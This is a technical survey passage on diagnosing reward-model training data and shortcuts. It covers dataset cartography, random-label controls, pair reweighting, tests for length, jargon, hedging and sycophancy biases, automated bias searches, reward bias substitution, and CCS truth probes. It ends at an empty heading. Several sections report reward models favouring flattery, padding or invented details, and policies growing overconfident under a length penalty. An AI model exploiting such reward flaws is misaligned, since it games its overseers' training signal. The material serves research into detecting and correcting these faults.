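Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, place each example on a map with two coordinates. Let $p_e$ be the probability of the recorded label after epoch $e$, out of $E$ epochs. Confidence is the average of these probabilities and variability is their standard deviation:

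$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}$$

Examples with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn. Those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous for the model.

Toneva and colleagues (2018) count forgetting events, which occur when the model gets an example right at one check and wrong at a later one. Pleiss and colleagues (2020) use the area under the margin, which is the recorded label's output minus the highest output for any other label, averaged across epochs. For a reward model, that difference is the margin. The table applies all four measures to three invented pairs.

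| Pair | Margin after each of five epochs | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events | Area under the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned at once | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Learned and lost again | 1, −1, 1, −1, 2 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Never learned | −2, −2, −2, −1, −1 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0 | −1.6 |

A count of forgetting events does not separate the first pair from the third, because examples the model never learns have no forgetting events. Low variability does not separate them either. The area under the margin separates all three, but it grows with the scores, so a cutoff from one run may not suit another. Late epochs also count more heavily in it if margins keep growing.

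None of these measures can reliably separate a mislabelled pair from one that is correctly labelled but hard. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested confidence as a detector of wrong labels by flipping 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset of two-option commonsense questions, and retraining. A classifier that used only confidence identified the flipped examples perfectly in a balanced test. But the test was easy because all the flipped examples came from the easy-to-learn region, where a wrong label contradicts what the model has learned from other examples.

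On the original labels, the same classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers then relabelled samples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. About a quarter to a third of the flagged examples were therefore neither mislabelled nor ambiguous. If those rates held for the full datasets, the classifier would have caught over a third of the mislabelled or ambiguous examples in SNLI, but only about 20 of more than 5,000 in WinoGrande. These are rough estimates because the samples were small.

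Deleting every low-confidence example can therefore throw away useful data. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained only on the hardest third of WinoGrande, accuracy on a separately collected test set was 87.2%, compared with 86.0% for the full dataset and 85.6% for a random third. Training on the most ambiguous third gave 87.6%. But training on only the most ambiguous 17% failed completely until they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

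These methods have two further problems with reward models. If the model trains for a single epoch, each pair has only one recorded probability, so its variability is zero. Developers can instead record probabilities every few hundred steps, but some will come from before the model has trained on the pair and some from after. The methods also don't include a run without the pair, so developers can't tell whether the model memorized it quickly or would have ranked it correctly anyway. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that the same maps can be drawn for held-out data by recording probabilities after each epoch. Developers could also split the data in half and train one model on each half. This takes two shorter runs and would give every pair one probability from a model that trained on it and one from a model that didn't, although a single probability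 of each kind is noisy.

### Training on random labels

Another control trains the model on random labels. No general rule predicts these labels, so training accuracy on them measures how much the model can memorize. Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that image classifiers could fit random labels almost perfectly.

To run this test on a reward model, a developer can randomly choose which response in each pair to label as chosen, train with the usual settings, and then measure accuracy on the same pairs. Suppose accuracy is 55% after one epoch and 90% after three. With those settings, the model can memorize little in one epoch but a great deal in three. The accuracy has to come from a fresh evaluation after training, because the training log for the first epoch records each pair before the model has learned from it.

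When annotators rank several responses to a prompt, shuffling the whole ranking is better than tossing a coin for each pair. Four responses give six pairs and 64 possible sets of coin tosses, but only 24 of these are consistent with a ranking. The rest contain cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can satisfy, so tossing coins would make the test understate the model's capacity. Shuffling rankings also helps check the held-out split, because accuracy on held-out pairs should then be 50%. If it is clearly higher, the model is probably inferring their order from other pairs in the same ranking.

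A model that reaches high accuracy on random labels has not necessarily memorized the real ones, because real preferences contain patterns that apply to many pairs, and the model may learn those and leave much of its capacity unused. The random-label test is more informative for comparing settings, such as different numbers of epochs or strengths of weight decay, than for judging one model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a related control for probes. They give each word a fixed random label, so a probe can do well on this control task only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe with 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, while one with 93% and 60% has a selectivity of 33. The second result is better evidence that the activations contain the information being probed for, even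 though the probe's accuracy on the real task is lower. The same control can be used for correctness classifiers built on frozen activations.

### From single pairs to their effect on other pairs

Counterfactual memorization measures how training on a pair affects the model's behaviour on that same pair. To correct a fault in a reward model, a developer needs to know how each training pair affects the model's behaviour on other inputs. The direct method would be to retrain the model once for every pair, giving that pair slightly more weight, but this is impractical with tens of thousands of pairs.

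*Patterning in Practice* estimates these effects from random variation around one trained model. A sampling procedure makes noisy gradient steps away from the trained weights, with a pull back toward them, and so produces many slightly different copies that all still fit the data. For each copy, the researchers record the loss on every training pair and on several sets of test pairs. The susceptibility of a test loss $\phi$ to a training pair $z$ is minus a covariance across the copies:

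$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell_z - L\right]$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. Suppose three copies have values of $\ell_z - L$ of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and test losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The copies that fit the pair better also do better on the test, the covariance is about 0.007 and the susceptibility is −0.007. Giving the pair more weight should therefore lower the test loss. If the test loss is the pair's own loss, a similar covariance gives a local estimate of how much the pair's weight affects its own fit, which is close in spirit to counterfactual memorization, although the paper does not use it that way.

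The susceptibilities form a matrix $\chi$ with one row per test loss and one column per training pair. To change the test losses in a chosen direction $d\mu$, the researchers give pair $j$ the weight

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

and retrain from the start. The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ finds the smallest set of changes that should produce the desired shift, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If a weight comes out negative, they swap the chosen and rejected responses and use its absolute value.

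They applied this to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on about 74,500 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset. They measured test losses on RM-Bench, where the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted on Easy pairs, matches the other in style on Normal pairs and is plainer on Hard pairs. The main target was a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower one on Normal and Hard pairs. A finer target set separate goals for each of five kinds of prompt, giving 15 losses. The accuracies below are averages over five random seeds.

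| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Target with 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Target with 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The main target raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 14.2 points and lowered it on Easy pairs by 14.0, so the model relied less on style but did not become more accurate overall. Normal pairs, where style does not help, are the best test of whether it judged content better, and accuracy on them fell by 1.5 points. Weights calculated from length alone did much worse. In a single run, they lowered Easy accuracy to 46.3% and the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points, though the researchers did not tune the strength of these weights.

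Each weight belongs to a particular pair, so the researchers could trace side effects to specific training pairs. With the main target, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy pairs whose prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, where a full answer should beat a short refusal. The researchers suspected 2,112 training pairs of the same kind, which had an average weight of 0.27. When they set those weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on Hard pairs remained. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between features and memorization, because the researchers changed the weights of the suspected pairs and measured the effect.

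The susceptibilities also revealed a fault in the data. About 2,500 pairs had identical susceptibilities because truncation had cut off both responses and left two identical texts. Such a pair has the same loss in every copy of the model. But a low weight doesn't generally mean a pair is bad. The finer target reduced the weight of many sound pairs from the magpie_ultra source because they helped more on Easy pairs than on Hard ones.

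The weights worked almost as well or better on other Gemma 2 models. Gains on Hard pairs were 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion, but only 2.8 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the susceptibility calculations, which took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. The results call for caution because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings. The changes in weight were also far too large for the linear approximation behind the formula, so the theory offers a direction to try but does not guarantee the outcome. The researchers also did not train a policy on the new scores.

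Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn the weights by differentiating through the training process. They compute how changing each training example's weight would change the final loss on a small target set, adjust the weights and repeat. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The target set was 6,796 science, mathematics and coding pairs, and the test set was another 6,796. The test loss was 0.578, which was 15% lower than with equal weights. The best method that only selects examples reached 0.619. They kept the test pairs out of the weight calculation, so this is a cleaner test than RM-Bench was for patterning. But better-scaled scores can also lower the loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ranking improved.

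## Testing whether the score rests on shortcuts

Reweighting training pairs to make a reward model rely less on style only works if the developer already knows that style is the problem. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal this when the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, because the shortcut predicts their labels too.

Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 700 of 1,000 held-out pairs. One reward model scores responses on content and ranks 75% of pairs correctly, both where the longer response won and where the shorter one did. Another relies heavily on length and ranks 93% of the first group correctly but only 33% of the second. Its overall accuracy is also 75%, from 651 and 99 correct pairs. Splitting the test set by length distinguishes the two models, but the developer has to think of length first. Longer responses also tend to differ in other ways,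 such as detail and formatting, and a split can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of length. Most tests for shortcuts therefore change the input or the hidden state and measure how the score changes.

### Taking away the input that should matter

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Doing this properly requires the premise, but in 2018 Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues separately trained classifiers on hypotheses alone and got accuracies well above chance on several datasets. This was possible because the wording of a hypothesis helped predict its label. For example, annotators who had to contradict a caption often used words like "nobody".

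The same control works for reward models if the developer removes or replaces the prompt. Training a new model on the responses alone measures how well the labels can be predicted without the prompts. To measure how much an existing model uses the prompt, the developer can swap each prompt in a set of held-out pairs for an unrelated one and score the pairs again. If accuracy only drops from 75% to 70%, the model gets most of its accuracy from the responses alone, much like the summary scorer that LeVine and colleagues tested with random prompts. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, because a fluent response is usually better than a garbled one whatever the prompt.

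A large drop in accuracy without the prompt doesn't rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts depend on the prompt. For example, a reward model that favours responses repeating the user's opinion can't use this shortcut when the prompt containing that opinion is removed, so its accuracy drops just as a sound model's would.

The most extreme version of this control keeps only the length of each response. *A Long Way to Go* applied it in 2023 to three preference datasets and to 7-billion-parameter Llama reward models trained on them. The last column gives the average correlation between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

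| Dataset | Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers, human labels) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical answers, upvotes) | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (dialogue, synthetic labels) | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

In one study, always choosing the longer response achieved 44% to 50% of the reward models' advantage over guessing. The researchers then trained policies on the reward models' scores and compared responses of similar length from before and after training. In this comparison, only 2% of the gain in score remained on WebGPT, against 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

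They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. In comparisons judged by language models, the resulting policies beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets. Policies trained on the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Any bias the judges had toward longer answers can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the length formula did (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of comparisons.

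To find out where the preference for length came from, the researchers tracked each training pair's margin over several epochs. Most pairs had an average margin near zero. Among the rest, the larger the margin, the more often the chosen response was the longer one. Pairs with strongly negative margins mostly had a shorter chosen response, so the models' most confident mistakes came mostly from preferring the longer response. The researchers suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer response is the correct choice, dominates training.

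Their attempts to fix the problem support this only in part. Retraining on about half of the data, selected for low confidence, barely reduced the correlation on WebGPT, from 0.72 to 0.67. Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference, brought the correlation close to zero on WebGPT and Stack. It also lowered accuracy by eight to nine points, presumably in part because length still predicted the labels of the test pairs. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing, so a balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a scorer that ignores length. The best results came from adding pairs in which a rejected response to the right prompt beats a chosen response to some other prompt. Those pairs force the model to use the prompt, and they lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy.

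### Changing one feature at a time

A correlation between score and length also reflects whatever else usually comes with length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolates single features by comparing pairs of responses that differ in little else. It covers length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 queries for each.

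For each query, a language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Rewriting also causes other changes, such as smoother wording. Both rewrites have these changes, so comparing them avoids mixing the changes with the feature, as a comparison between the first rewrite and the original would.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork data. They measured how often the models gave the higher score to the version with more of the feature, and how often the models disagreed with the majority vote of three people on each pair. The disagreement rate averaged 39.4%. They call this rate "miscalibration", although it compares choices, not probabilities.

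The two measures have to be read together. The models favoured the more structured response 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often and the disagreement rate was only 12.6%, so the high rate alone doesn't show a severe bias. In the sycophancy test, the models chose the flattering response slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of pairs, because models and people often chose the flattering response on different pairs.

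Disagreement between the models and people was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. The models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people preferred it 20.9% of the time. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the models' choices on jargon were essentially useless for predicting people's choices.

The results for length are less certain. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%, but the people agreed with each other about as much as they would have by voting at random. On a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, their agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Random voting would give 75%, or about 71% if a third of the votes were ties. Agreement was higher for vagueness, at 85.7%, but those raters were the researchers, who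 knew what the experiment was about.

The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured. The figure for jargon was only 54.4%, so the models seem to have turned a slight preference in the data into a much stronger one.

As a remedy, the researchers took pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response, and fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Disagreement fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. For length, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from −17.8 to +11.0, and for structure and sycophancy it rose by about 4 points. Because the feature appears only in the rejected response in the new pairs, the models can learn the opposite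 shortcut of penalizing it everywhere.

The five tests cover only these features, in short English conversations, at the strength the rewriter gave them. They can still miss a feature that affects the score only in combination with another, or only on some kinds of prompt.

### Estimating many features at once

Rewriting responses for every suspected feature is slow. *SEAL* (2024) instead uses responses that already exist, marks which features each one has, and fits a regression:

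$$s_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, a_{i\tau} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $a_{i\tau}$ is 1 if the response has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, the feature's imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same. *SEAL* distinguishes target features, which the training is meant to instil, from spoiler features, which are called shortcuts here. It also fits the regression to scores from before training on the preference data, to measure what that training added.

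Suppose being polite adds 0.2 points to a response's score and being long adds 1. If 80% of the polite responses are long but only 20% of the others are, polite responses score 0.8 points higher on average. A regression with both features recovers 0.2 and 1. If nobody has labeled which responses are long, the regression attributes the full 0.8 to politeness.

Omitted features can therefore make a harmless feature look like a shortcut or hide a real one. If polite responses were usually short, the estimated effect of politeness could vanish or turn negative. A coefficient can also be near zero because opposite effects cancel, as when lists raise scores on how-to questions and lower them elsewhere. When comparing a model before and after training, it helps to divide each set of scores by its standard deviation first, because tripling all the scores triples every coefficient.

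### Removing a feature from the hidden state

Regression shows that scores and features go together in existing responses. A more direct test is to remove the feature from the hidden state and see whether the score changes. *One Bias After Another* does this by taking the average hidden state of responses with the feature, subtracting the average of those without it, and scaling the result to length 1. The resulting direction $p$ is a simple linear probe. Subtracting a hidden state's component along $p$ changes the score to

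$$s' = w \cdot h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the removal, usually 1. At that strength, the correction is the same as replacing the reward head $w$ by $w - (w \cdot p)\,p$. For example, if $w = (0.5, 1)$, $h = (3, 2)$ and $p = (1, 0)$, the score falls from 3.5 to 2, which is what a head of $(0, 1)$ would give. The correction needs no retraining and adds almost nothing to the cost of scoring. But if the head is at right angles to $p$, it has no effect at all, however clearly the hidden state represents the feature.

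The researchers tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. To test the effect of length, they used school math problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer that a language model had padded to more than twice that length. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after removal |
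|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa seems able to judge mathematics when the correct answer is long, but removing the length direction shows that it does no better than chance. The newer models, whose developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length, instead penalize length enough to rank some wrong answers above correct ones. Mistakes introduced by the padding could account for some of this, although removing the length direction closes most of the gap in three of the four newer models.

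Hedging was a bigger problem. When a correct answer began by saying that the writer wasn't entirely sure, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. Removing the hedging direction reduced the penalty to less than 2 points in every recent model. The remaining preference for confident wording was also more sensible, because it depended more on whether the model ranked the answers correctly. On one question set, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred confident wording for correct answers 99% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 87% when it did not. After the removal, the figures were 74% and 23%.

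The strength of the removal needs tuning. In a related test, each answer came with a label of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. At full strength, the removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the removal harmed neither model.

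Corrections also reduced position bias, a tendency to favour answers by their place in a list, in some models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of the original 70.1% after each of these corrections, but the paper's formal test only rules out a loss of more than 5 points.

This treatment did not fix two other biases. To test for sycophancy, the researchers chose questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models scored the wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also removed agreement with users who were right. On mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B then favored wrong suggestions more often (89%, up from 76%) and helpful ones much less often (28%, down from 96%). Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states could not cleanly separate harmful from helpful agreement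 in any of the models, so there may be no single direction to remove.

The other resistant bias concerns the style of particular language models, which the reward models trained on PRISM had also learned to recognize. The researchers measured how much more probable a response was under each of ten language models than under the others, and correlated this with the score. The correlations were weak, around 0.1 on average, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The analysis doesn't hold quality constant, so some of this could reflect real differences in quality.

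The paper calls length, hedging and position low-complexity biases and the other two high-complexity. These labels describe how the biases respond to one correction, and they can vary between models. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, for example, a classifier could still partly detect length after the removal. If removing a direction leaves the score unchanged, the test can't distinguish between a model that doesn't use the feature and a probe that found the wrong direction.

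### Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

All of these tests begin with a list of suspected shortcuts. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to produce the list. One model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes features that high-scoring responses seem to share. Another model edits responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score but makes a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefer the version without it.

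The pipeline keeps the candidates that best combine high reward with low approval from the judge, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats the process. At the end, three different models redo the edits on new prompts to reduce the chance that one model's quirks produce a false result.

The researchers applied it to Skywork-Llama-8B, then the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, using prompts on 20 topics. Seven topics produced 17 candidates, 10 of which were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. On questions about politics, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. The search on that topic had started from a typo in one sampled response. Typos and doubled words lowered the score, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised it. Another candidate led the researchers to test invented details directly.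 In answers about made-up events, plausible false details raised the score by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time.

Testing on narrow topics also exposed preferences that a test pooling all prompts could miss. Lists added 2.3 points to the score on requests for how-to guides, but changed it by only 0.02 points across a broad mixture of prompts.

Wang and colleagues checked how much the search might miss by adding artificial preferences to the scores. The pipeline could propose the right feature even when noise far outweighed the added preference, but reliably only when fair shares of the sampled responses had and lacked the feature. Variation in later rounds can reach rarer features, as it did with the triple spaces. With equal numbers of candidates, five rounds found more than one round did, but each setting ran only once.

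A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no bias exists. It may overlook rare features, and because it detects disagreement with the judge, it can't find any bias the judge shares. This is a real risk for sycophancy. The three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges, including an earlier Claude model, chose the flattering response roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. The judge can also mark down behavior that isn't a fault. One of the ten confirmed "biases" is suggesting a mental health professional to people distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many readers would consider good advice. The researchers also point out that a policy may never learn some of these habits, because text like the triple-spaced responses is so unlikely at the start of training that it may never be sampled.

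### When a correction moves the problem

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that subtracting an identified shortcut from the score can push the policy toward a different one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against Skywork-Llama-8B for 600 steps, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds for each penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
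|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended and didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. A developer who checked only response length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both changes. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty was the cause.

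How it did so is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues argue that pressure on length shifted to confidence. This is plausible because hedges take up tokens and this reward model already penalized them heavily. In the tests described above, hedging lowered its accuracy by 27 points. But a length penalty would discourage hedging even if hedging had no effect on the reward model's score, and shorter answers also leave less room for working out the facts. Repeating the experiment after removing the hedging direction from the reward model would help distinguish these explanations.

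Removing length from a score can make the optimized policy's responses more confident. Suppose the starting policy's responses vary in length and confidence, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two have a correlation of −0.5 because hedges add words. If the score is length plus confidence and the KL penalty has strength 1, the best policy raises the average of each feature by its own weight in the score plus the correlation times the other's weight. Both rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If length is subtracted from the score, the best policy instead lowers length by 0.5 and raises confidence by 1, relative to the starting policy. The score's weight on confidence is the same in both cases, but rewarding length had limited the rise in confidence because longer responses tend to be less confident.

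If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the starting policy, confidence would rise by 1 with or without the correction. The reward model, the correction and any fixed test set are identical in both cases, so every measurement on that test set gives the same result in both. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They construct four starting policies for which the same correction has different results. It succeeds in the first, succeeds but increases another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overcorrects and lowers true quality in the fourth. Every score computed on the fixed test set is the same in all four cases, even if the test set includes the true reward of each response.

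A length correction can appear to work when tested on pooled responses but fail among responses to the same prompt, which are what best-of-n sampling compares. Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve of score against length and subtract it. Across the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*, this lowered the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to all prompts were pooled, but raised it slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among responses to the same prompt. When AllenAI-Llama-8B was used to select from 64 candidates per mathematics question, the correction reduced the share of correct selections from 71.5% to 67.9%.

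Removing the length direction from the hidden states did better on the same test, lowering the correlation within prompts to 0.04. On AlpacaEval, the corrected model's selections for AllenAI-Llama-8B still won only 46% of comparisons with the uncorrected model's. The two papers share three authors, so this comparison needs independent confirmation.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing a policy, or at least running best-of-n sampling, with both the original and the corrected score, starting from at least two different models. They recommend comparing the results on true quality and on every other suspect feature, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all of this evidence. The comparison requires an independent measure of quality, and it can only rule out a shift to features that developers chose to track.

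## Constant, collapsed and trivial solutions

Some training objectives allow solutions in which the model's output depends little or not at all on the input. A reward model that relies on a shortcut, by contrast, still gives different responses different scores. A constant score is easy to spot under the Bradley-Terry loss because the loss stays at ln 2. Under other objectives, a trivial solution achieves a perfect result, so it helps to work out the best a trivial solution could do before reading any training curve.

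### A reward of zero explains any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from an expert's behaviour by finding rewards that would make the observed actions optimal. Ng and Russell named degeneracy as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), because a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Martin points out in *Lecture6 IRL* that this set always includes a reward of zero everywhere.

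Suppose an agent starts in a hall and can go left into room A or right into room B, where it then stays for good. The expert goes left. This choice is optimal under any rewards that make A at least as good as B, such as 1 for A and 0 for B, 5 for both, or 0 for both. When every state has the same reward, all actions are equally good, so whatever the expert does is optimal.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. One version maximizes the gap between the best action and the second best in each state. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that this requires a limit on the rewards, since larger rewards widen the gap. They add that developers who want a reward that is zero in most states can also subtract a penalty on its size. In the example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each later step counts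 for 0.9 times as much as the one before, going left is worth $9(R_A - R_B)$ more than going right. This difference is largest at $R_A = 1$ and $R_B = -1$. If the objective subtracts $\lambda$ per unit of reward, this remains the best solution until $\lambda$ reaches 9. Above 9, the penalty is too strong and the best reward is zero everywhere, which is the solution that maximizing the gap was meant to exclude.

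Checking that the expert's behaviour is optimal under the recovered reward can't detect a zero reward, because every behaviour is optimal under it. Two tests that can are measuring how much more reward the expert's behaviour earns than the alternatives, and training a new agent on the recovered reward. Under a zero reward, the new agent would go left to room A, as the expert did, only by chance. Neither test shows that the recovered reward is the true one, because an expert who only slightly preferred room A would have behaved in the same way. Preference pairs rule out the zero reward because each label records a strict preference, which equal scores can't reproduce.

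### Truth probes that satisfy every condition except truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes to answer yes-no questions from a language model's activations without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". A linear probe reads the activations for each text and gives the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the text is true. Exactly one of the two should be true, so the probabilities should add up to 1. A probe can satisfy this by answering 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues added a second term that rewards confidence:

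$$L_{\mathrm{CCS}} = \left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The confidence term also has a trivial solution, which is to call both texts false. The table shows the loss for probes that give the same outputs for every question.

| Probe's answer to every question | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
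| Both texts false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best equal probabilities | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Always "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A loss stuck near 0.20 therefore suggests a constant probe, much as a loss stuck near ln 2 suggests a constant reward model. The last row is more serious, because a probe that only detects the word "Yes" has a perfect loss. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and did the same for the "No" texts. The probe's average output before the sigmoid is then equal for the two groups, so a linear probe can't separate them by their endings.

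Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The language models' own answers, after being balanced between the two labels, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS finds two groups of answers but doesn't determine which group is "true". Burns and colleagues therefore tried both assignments and reported the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe scores at least 50%.

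The confidence term rules out a probe that is undecided on every question, but many other wrong solutions remain. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the optimal loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let $h$ be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. For 20 questions, there are over a million ways to assign the answers, and all of them have zero loss.

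The proof doesn't show that training finds such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes training does find. They added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Accuracy at predicting the review's sentiment fell to chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and then gave a randomly chosen opinion as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

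Real datasets rarely contain features as clean as these inserted ones, and the text about Alice is almost an instruction to repeat her view. In a third experiment, the prompts described only Alice's general attitude, which affected her answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on those examples. Simpler clustering methods that ignore consistency made similar predictions to CCS. This suggests that the most prominent difference in the activations determines the result and that the loss contributes little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failures in the same way. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent feature, and CCS then finds the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge.

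An easy test that doesn't rely on the loss is to insert a random feature and check whether the probe follows it. Comparing probes trained from different starting weights also helps, because they should agree if the data determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because when Alice's opinion was stated explicitly, the probes no longer split into two groups but were consistently wrong.

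### When one answer is nearly always right

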